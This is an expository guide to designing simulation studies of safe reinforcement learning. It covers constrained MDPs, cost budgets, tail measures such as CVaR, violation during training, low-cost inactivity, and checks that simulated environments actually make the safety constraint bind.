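# Designing simulation studies of safe reinforcement learning

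## What a simulation study of safe reinforcement learning can show

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller observes the state of a system, such as the joint angles of a robot, and picks an action, such as a set of motor torques. The system moves to a new state, and the controller receives a reward, a number that scores the step. Early in training, the actions are close to random. Over millions of steps, the training procedure makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. This produces a *policy*, a rule that maps each observation to an action. Safe reinforcement learning also aims to limit the harm the controller does during training, afterwards or both.

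Learning by trial and error is itself hazardous in the real world, but it hurts nobody in a simulator. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments, gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random when training starts and could hit the people working nearby.

Simulated trials are also fast. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured a peak of roughly 340,000 steps per second on a task in which a humanoid robot walks, part of *CRAX*, a set of simulated tasks for comparing safe reinforcement learning methods. At that rate, the 500 million steps in each of their training runs take about 25 minutes to simulate. A physical robot that makes one step every 0.015 seconds, as the simulated one does, would have to walk for 87 days without a break. Most of the evidence about safe reinforcement learning therefore comes from simulators, and it supports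 some claims much better than others.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model of the task is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action, plus chance, and on nothing earlier. "Constrained" means that each step yields a *cost* as well as a reward: a number, zero or higher, that measures unsafe behaviour. One trial, from a starting state to termination or the time limit, is an *episode*, and the total reward collected in it is the *return*. In the version that Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use, the aim is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

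$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t\Big] \le d .$$

Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the cost at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps in the episode. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all the episodes that the policy could produce, accounting for randomness in the starting state, the actions and the system's motion. The *budget* $d$ is the largest cost per episode that qualifies as safe in the study. Many training procedures give later steps less weight, but Tetteh and Fleming evaluate finished policies on the unweighted totals.

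Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot that walks in a vertical plane, can illustrate how reward, cost and budget work together in a task with a speed limit. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) lists three terms in the robot's reward: a bonus for staying upright, the forward speed, and a deduction for motor effort. A fall ends the episode. The cost, which *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) defines for a family of such robots, is 1 at every step above the speed limit and 0 otherwise. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps and the budget is 25, so a policy may on average exceed the limit in 2.5% of the steps of a full episode. In the easiest version that Tomilin and colleagues built, the limit is 2.34 metres per second and a step lasts 0.008 seconds. A full episode therefore lasts eight seconds, of which the robot may on average spend 0.2 seconds above the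 limit.

### Why the cost stays apart from the reward

Deducting a fixed penalty from the reward at each unsafe step would be simpler, but the right penalty is hard to choose. Suppose the walking robot earns one point per step for each metre per second, and can either walk at 2.3 or run at 3.0, where running counts as unsafe. Running earns 0.7 points more per step, so the best policy runs for the whole episode if the penalty is 0.5 and never runs if it is 0.9. No penalty corresponds to "at most 25 unsafe steps on average", and the value at which the behaviour flips depends on how fast the robot can run, which nobody knows before training. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) argue more generally in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a designer cannot translate a safety requirement into the right penalty and check it before training. A penalty that is too small produces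 unsafe behaviour, and with one that is too large the controller may learn nothing.

When the cost is separate from the reward, the designer sets an acceptable level of cost and the algorithm adjusts the penalty to meet it. OpenAI describes a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it. *Lagrangian* algorithms work this way, raising the penalty while the average cost is above the budget and lowering it when the cost is below.

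Tomilin and colleagues compared the two designs on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, using variants of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm. The variant that subtracts cost from reward stayed within the budget on 88% of tasks at the easiest level, 38% at the middle level and 25% at the hardest. The Lagrangian variant did so on 88%, 100% and 100%, although its rewards were low. A penalty tuned separately for each task might have narrowed the gap, but tuning it means training, measuring the cost and training again, which is roughly what the Lagrangian variant does within a single run.

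*Position* (2025), which argues for constraints in deep learning generally, concedes that fixed penalties fit into existing training software and often give a serviceable result, but objects to using them where the requirement is not negotiable. A more basic worry is that somebody still has to write the cost function and can get it wrong. Ray and colleagues reply that designers could learn costs from human judgments, just as they learn rewards. The walking robot task has this problem. Its recorded cost doesn't include falls, and a fall stops the count of fast steps, so a policy that sprints for 20 steps and then collapses stays within the budget. "Safe" in a simulation study means safe by the recorded cost, so readers need to know what that cost leaves out.

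### Kinds of safety limit

The budget on average cost is only one way to write a limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) adds limits on the worst cases. The main kinds are:

- Expected cost: the average cost per episode stays within the budget, as in the formula above.
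- Per-step limit: the cost stays below a threshold at every step.
- Violation probability: the share of episodes that break the limit stays below a stated figure, such as 1%.
- Worst episodes: the average cost of, say, the worst 10% of episodes, known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR), stays within the budget.

This choice can change whether a policy appears safe. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy with no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten exceeds the budget, and the average cost of the worst 10% is four times the budget. They found the same pattern in trained policies. On a navigation task with a budget of 25, constrained policy optimization (CPO), an algorithm designed to limit expected cost, had an average cost of 19 over three runs, while the worst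 10% of episodes averaged 139.

A limit on average cost can guarantee a limit on violation probability, but only if the cost limit is very strict. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. For the walking robot, an expected number of 25 gives no information about this probability, because no probability exceeds 1. Guaranteeing in this way that at most 1% of episodes contain any speeding would require a cost budget of 0.01. But a policy can meet the 1% limit without meeting that budget. For example, a policy that speeds for 100 steps in one episode out of 200 meets the limit with an average cost of 0.5, fifty times the budget. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a cost function on the same idea and deploys the resulting method on humanoid and flying robots. It also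 notes that limiting average cost is not equivalent to limiting violation probability.

### Safety during training and safety of the finished policy

The CMDP formula constrains only the policy that training should end with, not the policies used along the way. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the stricter requirement as $J_C(\pi_n) \le d$ for every $n$, where $\pi_n$ is the policy used in training episode $n$ and $J_C$ is its expected cost. Meeting this requirement takes some prior knowledge of the system, because without it there is no basis for calling any first policy safe. The paper's guarantee assumes a model with a known bound on its error, and at least one policy that is safe for every system within that bound.

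Results at the end of training can hide how much an algorithm violated a safety constraint earlier. Tomilin and colleagues followed several constrained algorithms through training on a humanoid robot with a speed limit. All of them finished within the budget for speeding, but all except one had exceeded it earlier in training. The worst one's overshoot, averaged over the whole of training, was larger than the budget itself. The exception, FOCOPS, barely learned the task, so the fact that it stayed within the budget is weak evidence of safe learning.

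If the walking robot learns entirely in a simulator and its policy then stays fixed, the speeding during training harmed nobody, and only the finished policy needs testing. If learning will continue on the physical robot, every intermediate policy will drive real motors, so the study also has to measure cost during training. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the return and cost of the final policy, along with the average cost per step over all of training.

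### Three claims and the evidence for each

A conclusion such as "the method is safe" can mean three different things, and each needs its own kind of sample. The terms *algorithm* and *run* help to tell these meanings apart. An algorithm is a training procedure, with fixed settings, that produces policies. A run is one complete execution of an algorithm from one random *seed*, and it produces one policy. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so it determines the chance events of the run.

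| Claim | What the researchers sample | Example with the walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| This policy is safe in this simulator | Episodes | Test one finished policy in 1,000 new episodes |
| This algorithm usually produces safe policies in this simulator | Runs | Train from ten seeds and test each of the ten policies |
| This policy will be safe on the physical system | Physical trials | Let the real robot walk many times and record its speed |

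The claim about a single policy is the easiest to support. Researchers freeze the policy, run it in new episodes and record the cost of each. They also have to say how the policy picks its actions, since many policies assign probabilities to actions and can either take the most likely one or sample one at random. In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026), policies from a Lagrangian version of PPO broke a constraint in 12 of 3,000 simulated test missions when they chose actions deterministically, and in 174 when they sampled them.

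Running one trained policy for a thousand episodes gives only one observation of the algorithm that trained it. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a trained policy to one laboratory rat and the algorithm to the rat's subspecies. Nobody would describe the subspecies after watching one rat in a maze, however often it ran. Training runs differ because the neural network starts from random values and each policy then learns from different experience. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) therefore measures variation between training runs separately from variation between repeated trials of one fixed policy.

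Runs of the same algorithm often differ enough in safety to change a study's conclusion. In the air-mission study, five of the 12 policies trained to limit expected cost exceeded the budget when each was tested on 1,000 missions with randomly drawn actions. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports that, on a simulated task called FormulaOne, average cost was within the budget in three of five runs of one algorithm, one of two runs of another and one of three runs of a third. These are too few runs to rank the algorithms, but they show that a researcher who trained an algorithm only once could easily have found it either within or over the budget. Averaging over runs can also hide these differences. Five walking policies with average costs of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 90 have a mean of 22, which is within the budget, although the last policy spends 9% of a full episode above the speed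 limit.

An algorithm's good safety record also doesn't show that a particular policy it trained is safe. If 19 out of 20 training runs produce a safe walker, an engineer may still install the unsafe one, so the policy chosen for installation needs its own test episodes.

Generalising to the physical system is harder, because adding simulated episodes or runs does not remove an error they all share. Suppose a policy walks at a steady 2.30 metres per second under a limit of 2.34. We should expect such a thin margin, since the reward increases with speed right up to the limit. If the physical robot moves 2% faster than the simulated one, it walks at 2.346 metres per second, and the cost of a full episode jumps from 0 to 1,000. More simulated episodes would only have given a more precise estimate of the cost in simulation, which is 0.

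*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the real cost is at most the simulated cost plus a term that grows with the mismatch between simulated and real motion, so a policy that stays within its cost limit in the simulator can exceed it in reality. The paper also tests domain randomization, the common practice of training across many versions of the simulator with randomly varied physical parameters. In experiments on physical robots, domain randomization alone did not reliably keep the real cost within the limit.

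Evidence about the physical robot has to include trials on it that record its speed as well as its progress. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, warns that a policy's skill can transfer to hardware while the assumption behind its safety fails. For example, a robot may cross the laboratory without falling but exceed its speed limit the whole way. The trials are also evidence only about the policy tested. Retraining from another seed gives a different policy, so *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) proposes a method that tests every new candidate against data from the real system before it replaces the old policy.

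## Choosing measures of safety and performance

Testing a policy in simulation gives a return and a total cost for each episode. A study has to reduce hundreds of these pairs to a few summary measures, and the choice of measures can determine which algorithm looks best. Researchers should therefore choose the measures before training starts, when nobody knows which ones will favour their own method.

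### Measures of cost across test episodes

Let $C_i$ be the total cost of test episode $i$, and $n$ the number of test episodes. The simplest measure is the mean episodic cost:

$$\bar{C} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i .$$

The mean cost per episode estimates the quantity that the CMDP constrains, so any study of an algorithm built for that constraint has to report it. But it depends only on the total cost across episodes, not on how that cost is distributed among them. A walking robot that exceeds the speed limit for 10 steps in every episode has a mean cost of 10, and so does one that never speeds in 90 episodes out of 100 but speeds for 100 steps in each of the other ten.

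The violation rate separates these two robots. It is the share of episodes whose cost exceeds the budget $d$:

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[C_i > d],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The steady robot has a rate of 0 and the erratic one a rate of 10%. If the requirement were "no speeding at all", the threshold would be 0 instead of 25, and the steady robot's rate would jump to 100%.

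The violation rate counts a cost of 26 the same as a cost of 900. To catch severe cases, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* adds a "catastrophe rate", the share of episodes with a cost above four times the budget. With any such threshold, a small change in cost can greatly change the result. The erratic robot's bad episodes each have a cost of exactly 100, which is not above $4 \times 25$, so its catastrophe rate is 0. One more unsafe step in each bad episode would raise it to 10%.

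CVaR measures how bad the worst episodes are. Sort the costs from lowest to highest, $C_{(1)} \le \dots \le C_{(n)}$, and average the highest $k = \alpha n$ of them:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=n-k+1}^{n} C_{(i)} .$$

With 100 episodes and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the average over the ten episodes with the highest cost. It is 10 for the steady robot and 100 for the erratic one. Tetteh and Fleming call a policy *tail-safe* if this average is within the budget. That is stricter than a limit on the mean, although a few episodes may still exceed the budget.

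CVaR depends heavily on the fraction $\alpha$. For the erratic robot, it is 100 over the worst 10% of episodes, 40 over the worst 25% and 20 over the worst half, which is within the budget. Published studies use different fractions, so their figures are often not comparable. A small fraction also leaves few episodes to average, so the estimate is noisy and needs an interval around it. If violations are much rarer than one episode in a hundred, 100 test episodes will usually contain none.

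Publishing one curve gives readers all three measures and lets them apply their own threshold. The curve shows, for every cost level $b$, the share of episodes whose cost exceeds $b$. The area under it is the mean cost, its height at $b = d$ is the violation rate, and its right-hand end determines the CVaR. For the erratic robot, the curve is flat at 10% from 0 to 100 and then drops to zero, which gives an area of 10. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar curve, called the violation-depth profile, that gives later steps less weight.

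The measures can also disagree about real policies. Tetteh and Fleming trained a simulated robot to reach goals while avoiding hazards, and varied the number of hazards. With one hazard, 90% of episodes were within the budget and the worst 10% had an average cost of 41. With two hazards, 94% were within the budget, but the worst 10% had an average cost of 116. The second policy has a lower violation rate but a much higher CVaR. Its six unsafe episodes must have had an average cost of at least 177, because the other four episodes in the worst ten had costs of at most 25 each. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of hazards.

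### How large the tail is in practice

Tetteh and Fleming's main experiment tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. Three add a Lagrangian penalty to a general-purpose method: PPO, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) or soft actor-critic (SAC). The other two are CPO and FOCOPS. Each finished policy ran for 100 test episodes, each with a new layout of goals and hazards, and always took its average action instead of sampling one. The budget was 25.

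| Task | Algorithm | Runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
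| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The worst tenth of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. However, the mean cost also exceeds the budget in eight of the nine rows, so it alone would have been enough to reject those policies. Only CPO, the case described earlier, is safe on average and unsafe in the tail. Two algorithms show the same pattern on another task, PointPush1, with mean costs of 8 and 20 and CVaRs of 76 and 204, respectively. In all three cases the return was low or close to zero.

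The small number of runs is a serious weakness. Each row is based on one to four runs, and only PointGoal1 has results for all five algorithms. The largest figure, 18.2 times the budget, comes from one policy, although a separate comparison in the paper gave a similar CVaR of 475 from three runs of the same algorithm on the same task. The results are good evidence that large tails occur, but there are too few runs to rank the algorithms by the size of their tails.

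Stricter constraints didn't solve the problem on these tasks. The paper reports 38 training runs across four approaches, including giving the policy its remaining budget as an input and raising the penalty according to the worst recent episodes. On PointGoal1, return fell towards zero as the constraint tightened, while the CVaR stayed above about 130.

Results were very different for robots with a speed limit. OQ-SAC, a variant of SAC that penalises the predicted cost of the worst outcomes, was tail-safe in every run on three of four simulated bodies and in four of five runs on the fourth, the walking robot Walker2d. The failing run had a CVaR of 28.3, but the five runs averaged only 10.7, which is why the paper calls a method safe only if every run passes. Other methods also controlled the tail. Ordinary SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe in every run on two of the bodies, and in single runs on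 the other two when it trained with a budget of 5 or 10 instead of 25.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when a policy can often produce episodes that are both safe and high in return. In 200 test episodes of a Walker2d policy, 99.5% were safe, and the median return of the safe ones was 2,962. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes combined safety with a high return. This explanation fits the data, but the tasks with a controllable tail all involved locomotion and the rest all involved navigation, so some other difference between the two groups could be responsible.

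CVaR still needs to be measured when an algorithm is trained to limit it. WCSAC, another variant of SAC, penalises an estimate of the worst 10% of future costs. It was tail-safe on two of the four bodies, but on the one-legged Hopper its measured CVaR averaged 180. WCSAC's estimate gives later costs less weight and assumes a bell-shaped distribution, whereas the test uses the full cost of complete episodes.

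### Consecutive unsafe steps

All these measures depend on the total cost of an episode, but not on when the cost occurred. If the walking robot exceeds its limit for 24 time steps in an episode, the cost is 24 whether those steps are consecutive or spread out, with one at the peak of each stride.

Milosevic and colleagues argue that a cumulative budget is natural for quantities such as fuel or total exposure, but often a poor way to describe limits on speed, torque or contact force, because walking slowly now does not make a later burst of speed any safer.

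Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure of unbroken unsafe stretches during training, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). They illustrate it with two paths through a forbidden zone that have similar total costs. The longest unsafe stretch is eight steps on one path and three on the other. In slightly simplified notation, the measure is

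$$\mathrm{MCC}(D) = \max_{\tau \in D} \frac{m_\tau}{l_\tau}, \qquad \mathrm{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{MCC}(D)\big].$$

Here $D$ is a batch of training episodes, $m_\tau$ is the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps in episode $\tau$, $l_\tau$ is the episode's length, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over batches. Eckel and colleagues calculate EMCC separately for each third of training and average only the highest 10% of batch values, so the result measures the riskiest exploration in each period.

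They compared five algorithms, running each three times, on a small task in which a point tries to get close to the centre of a forbidden region. Episodes last at most 50 steps and the cost limit is 5. On one version of the task, the final SAC-Lagrangian policies had an average cost of 3.3, compared with 9.4 for TRPO-Lagrangian. SAC-Lagrangian also had the lower cost per step over all of training, 0.20 compared with 0.24. But in the middle third of training, its EMCC was 0.63, equivalent to 31 consecutive unsafe steps in a full episode, while TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.22.

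TRPO-Lagrangian's policies learned to go straight through the forbidden region, which takes only a few steps but exceeds the cost limit. Its better EMCC therefore does not make it the safer algorithm, and EMCC is useful only alongside a measure of total cost.

Dividing by episode length can also be misleading when episodes can end early. A walking robot that exceeds the speed limit for 20 steps and then falls scores 1, the worst possible value, while one that exceeds it for 300 consecutive steps in a full 1,000-step episode scores 0.3. For robots that can fall, the number of consecutive steps, or their duration in seconds, is easier to interpret. The maximum over ten episodes also tends to be higher than the maximum over one, so a fair comparison needs batches of equal size.

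### Overshoot during training

For a robot that will learn on hardware, the simplest measure of safety during training is the average cost per step that Ray and colleagues recommend, but a cautious period late in training can offset a dangerous one early on. Tomilin and colleagues count only the cost above the budget:

$$\mathrm{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\big(\hat{C}(t) - d,\; 0\big)\, dt .$$

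$\hat{C}(t)$ is the policy's average episodic cost after $t$ training steps, and training lasts from $T_0$ to $T_1$. The measure is the amount by which this cost exceeds the budget, averaged over training and expressed as a fraction of the budget. It is 0 if the average cost never exceeded the budget, and 0.5 if the overshoot averaged half the budget.

On the easiest versions of the CRAX tasks, cumulative violation showed differences between algorithms that final results did not. P3O, an algorithm that adds a penalty when cost exceeds the budget, learned faster than two Lagrangian variants of PPO on five of eight tasks. However, on seven of the eight, it also had the highest cumulative violation of the four algorithms compared. The two Lagrangian variants had similar final results, but the one with a controller that damps swings in the penalty had lower cumulative violation on every task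 where either had any.

CumViol can also be misleading. With a budget of 25, an algorithm whose cost is 75 for the first tenth of training and stays within the budget afterwards scores $50 \times 0.1 / 25 = 0.2$. An algorithm whose cost is 30 throughout gets the same score. If the first algorithm trains for twice as long without any further violation, its score halves, although its robot has done just as much harm. Researchers should therefore fix the length of training, or also report the total cost in excess of the budget.

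The result also depends on whether runs are averaged before or after CumViol is calculated. Suppose two runs have constant costs of 5 and 45. Their average curve is constant at 25, which gives a CumViol of 0. Calculating CumViol for each run gives 0 and 0.8, which average 0.4. The same applies to any measure with a threshold.

Finally, $\hat{C}(t)$ is an average over episodes, so it can mask a few with very high cost. If the tests between updates switch off the random actions that the algorithm uses to explore, CumViol omits the cost of those actions. A study of learning on hardware should record the cost with those actions included.

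### Low cost from doing nothing

A robot that stands still never breaks a speed limit, so it would score perfectly on every measure so far. Cost is therefore informative only alongside a measure of performance. On the four-legged Ant, for example, WCSAC and OQ-SAC were both tail-safe in every run, but WCSAC had an average return of −683, compared with 2,656 for OQ-SAC.

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* shows how inactivity can complicate an apparent improvement in safety. The paper adds a reward bonus to PPO-Lagrangian based on how well images of the scene match descriptions of good driving. It compares ten policies trained with the bonus and ten trained without it on the hardest setting of MetaDrive, a driving simulator, testing each for 50 episodes. The bonus reduced the violation rate from 39.2% to 26.0% and the catastrophe rate from 31.6% to 19.4%.

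But with the bonus, 28.6% of episodes had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% for the baseline. Most of these passive episodes came from two of the ten training runs. Excluding passive episodes from both groups, the violation rates are about 36% with the bonus and 41% for the baseline, so the gap shrinks from 13 percentage points to five. This is only a rough check, because the cars may have stayed passive in traffic that was unusually easy or difficult, but it suggests that inactivity accounts for much of the difference.

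Other results weaken the case for the bonus. On the easiest setting, the catastrophe rate rose from 14.0% to 32.7%, and on the middle one it barely changed. On the hardest setting, a second set of five runs with the same bonus had a catastrophe rate of 27.6%, not far below the baseline's.

Average return would not have revealed that more of the cars were passive in the hardest setting, because it improved there from −653 to −468. Across all 36 policies, average return and average cost had a correlation of −0.995, so return added almost no information about driving beyond what cost already provided. A direct measure of progress, such as distance travelled or the share of routes completed, would have been more useful.

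The paper measured progress on FormulaOne, a simulated race track with seven stages. In 1,000 test episodes, no policy completed a stage. Across six groups of policies, the correlation between average cost and distance travelled was 0.98, though two of the groups accounted for much of that correlation. The paper calls low cost with a return near zero "degenerate" behaviour and doesn't count it as evidence of safety.

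Return can also mislead when an algorithm adds its own bonus to the reward, because the return in the training log includes that bonus. One group of FormulaOne policies had a logged return of 31.8 but a return of only 0.06 on the task's original reward. Comparisons should use the original reward.

A robot can also earn a respectable return without doing the task. If the walking robot's bonus for staying upright is one point per step, standing still earns about 1,000 points per episode with zero safety cost. A rule that flags returns near zero would miss this, but measuring the distance walked would reveal it.

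### Judging return and cost together

When algorithms are compared on both return and cost, one often has the higher return and another the lower cost. The CMDP implies that algorithms exceeding the cost budget should be discarded and the rest compared by return. Tomilin and colleagues count a "win" for the algorithm with the highest reward among those within the budget. Across 24 settings (eight tasks at three levels of difficulty), P3O had the most wins, with eight, but stayed within the budget in only 71% of the settings. The standard Lagrangian variant of PPO won twice and stayed within the budget in 96%. Studies that report wins should therefore also report how often each algorithm stayed within the budget.

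Under this rule, if the budget is 25, an algorithm with a mean cost of 24.9 can win but one with a mean cost of 25.1 cannot, even if the difference is due to chance. The choice of budget also affects the reward. When Tomilin and colleagues trained the Lagrangian variant, lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced the reward by much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. An algorithm that leads at one budget may not lead at another, so testing a few budgets is worthwhile if the real requirement is uncertain.

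Researchers can use a Pareto front to compare algorithms without choosing a budget. An algorithm is on the front if no other algorithm beats it on return or cost while being at least as good on the other. The front excludes algorithms that nobody should choose, but it often leaves several, some of them very unsafe. An algorithm that ignores cost can be on the front because it has the highest return.

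Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, a set of industrial planning tasks, choose among the algorithms on the front with a weighted score:

$$S_\alpha = \alpha \tilde{R} - (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{C} .$$

$\tilde{R}$ and $\tilde{C}$ are the return and the cost, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within the task. The weight $\alpha$, which is unrelated to the $\alpha$ in CVaR, is the importance of return relative to safety. The paper calculates the score for 101 weights from 0 to 1 and defines the best algorithm as the one that has the best score for the most weights.

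On a task of scheduling production and maintenance for three compressors, this procedure chose algorithms that were far from the budget of 25. Four of the eight algorithms were on the front. The table shows their results, along with values rescaled over all eight algorithms.

| Algorithm | Return | Cost | Rescaled return | Rescaled cost | Weights for which it wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | −1,273 | 19.85 | 0.30 | 0.00 | below 0.36 |
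| FOCOPS | −1,143 | 616 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.36 to 0.60 |
| SAC-Lagrangian and SAC-PID (identical results) | −274 | 11,461 | 1.00 | 0.98 | above 0.60 |

The two SAC variants win for the widest range of weights, although their cost is 458 times the budget. TRPO-Lagrangian, the only one of the eight algorithms within the budget, comes second. The SAC variants' high return is also suspect. Return on this task is the negative of spending on electricity and outside supplies, so an algorithm can raise it by leaving customers' demand unmet, which counts as a cost.

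The rescaling causes much of the problem. The worst algorithm on this task had a cost of 11,676, which sets the scale for all the others. A cost of 616, about 25 times the budget, becomes 0.05. The gap between TRPO-Lagrangian's cost and the budget becomes 0.0004, so meeting the safety requirement barely changes the score. Ramanujam and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling can shrink large differences in violations and favour algorithms with high returns.

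Each algorithm's score also depends on which others are in the study. Without the worst algorithm, TRPO-Lagrangian would rank first only for weights below 0.29 instead of 0.36, even though its own results would be the same. Dividing cost by the budget, instead of by the range of observed costs, would keep the scale the same whichever algorithms were included, and a value above 1 would show that an algorithm had exceeded the budget.

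A weighted score makes sense if return and cost are both in money and a business can trade one for the other. A speed limit should hold however high the return is, so for the walking robot, a sensible main rule is to require a mean cost of at most 25 in every run and then compare returns among the algorithms that pass. If occasional bad episodes could injure someone, the same limit should apply to the CVaR of the worst 10% of episodes. A plot of cost against distance walked, with one point per run, would show which policies walk far at high cost and which keep cost low by barely moving.

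## Choosing the simulated environments

A simulated environment consists of the robot and its surroundings, the reward, the cost, and the rules for starting and ending an episode. It can support a claim about safety only if it contains the hazard in question, rewards behaviour that breaks the safety limit, and still lets a policy do the task safely. It should also come in easier and harder versions, because nobody can rank algorithms that all pass or all fail. Researchers can check each of these points in a short pilot study.

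### The design of CRAX

CRAX (Tomilin et al., June 2026) is a useful example because the paper reports how an algorithm that ignores cost behaves on every task. The eight tasks cover five types of constraint: obstacles and hazard zones, speed limits, height limits, contact between certain feet and the floor, and boundaries. Each task has three levels, all with a cost budget of 25.

| Task | What adds cost | Main change from level 1 to level 3 | Mean cost of ordinary PPO at levels 1, 2 and 3 |
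|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: reach a series of targets | Obstacles and hazard zones | 12 hazards become 20, some of them solid | 100, 97, 193 |
| Push: push a block to a target | Obstacles and hazard zones | The target starts to move | 228, 368, 461 |
| Circle: orbit a fixed point | Leaving the arena, hazards | The arena shrinks and gains two hazards | 45, 99, 99 |
| Reach: touch a target with an arm | Any part of the arm over a hazard | 4 hazards become 10 | 85, 74, 106 |
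| Velocity: walk under a speed limit | Speed above the limit | The limit halves | 1,153, 1,245, 607 |
| Height: walk under a low ceiling | Body too high | The ceiling drops from 1.30 m to 1.00 m | 20, 52, 54 |
| Pathway: walk past hazard zones | Feet in a zone, falling | Maximum gap between zones shrinks from 6 m to 2 m | 15, 22, 37 |
| Lift: walk with some feet raised | Restricted feet on the floor | 2 restricted feet out of 6 become 4 | 60, 59, 136 |

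CRAX runs both simulation and training on a GPU. It reports training up to 200 times faster than comparable suites that simulate on CPUs. On three tasks shared with Safety-Gymnasium, its peak simulation speed was 25 to 180 times higher. The full set of experiments took two weeks, compared with an estimated "close to a year" on Safety-Gymnasium, about 25 times as long. Pilot runs are therefore quick. Ordinary PPO finished 500 million steps of the reaching task in 13 minutes.

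### Checking that the cost records the hazard

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* uses FormulaOne, a simulated race track whose easiest level has walls but no cost for hitting them. Every algorithm tested on that level finished with a mean cost of 0, including ordinary PPO, which had a mean cost of 217 on the next level, where collisions do count. The zeros are therefore not evidence of safe driving.

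In the pilot check, researchers cause each violation on purpose to test whether the cost registers it. For the walking robot, they can set the body's speed directly in the simulator and confirm that the cost is 1 at 2.5 metres per second and 0 at 2.2. They can then do the same for every other harm that the claim mentions. If the claim includes falls, this check would show that the standard speed-limit cost does not count them.

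### Checking that the constraint is binding

A constraint is binding if a policy trained only for reward would break it. The check is to train an algorithm that ignores cost, measure its mean cost $\bar{C}_0$, and divide by the budget:

$$B = \frac{\bar{C}_0}{d}.$$

If $B$ is at most 1, an algorithm can pass the safety test without doing anything about safety. This happened in three of CRAX's 24 combinations of task and level: Height at level 1 ($B = 0.8$) and Pathway at levels 1 and 2 ($B = 0.6$ and 0.9). At level 1, these two tasks cannot separate PPO-based methods on safety. On Height at level 1 and Pathway at level 2, ordinary PPO had the highest return of the algorithms within the budget, so the usual rule ranks it first even though it does not take safety into account.

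A low ratio can also mean that the algorithm learned the task badly. Ordinary SAC exceeded the budget on Height at level 1, where PPO did not. On Goal at level 2, FOCOPS earned a return of 73 within the budget while ordinary PPO earned 30, so PPO was far from the best return available. A pilot should therefore train at least two reward-only algorithms, several times each, and check their returns as well as their costs. If the constraint does not bind, researchers can tighten the limit or leave the task out of the safety comparison.

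In *Safety-Gymnasium*, ordinary PPO's mean cost was 1.3 to 38 times the cost limit on the 26 single-robot tasks with published results. For the walking robot, it was 36 times the limit, or about 900, which is equivalent to speeding for nine-tenths of a full episode.

But a strongly binding constraint may still be easy to satisfy. In the same results, which cover eight constrained algorithms, mean cost exceeded the cost limit in 87 of the 160 combinations of algorithm and task on the 20 navigation tasks, but in only four of 48 on the six speed-limit tasks. All eight algorithms kept the walking robot within the cost limit, with returns between 27% and 51% of ordinary PPO's. At that speed limit, researchers can use the walking task to compare algorithms on return but hardly on mean cost. A lower speed limit, or a stricter measure such as CVaR, might separate them.

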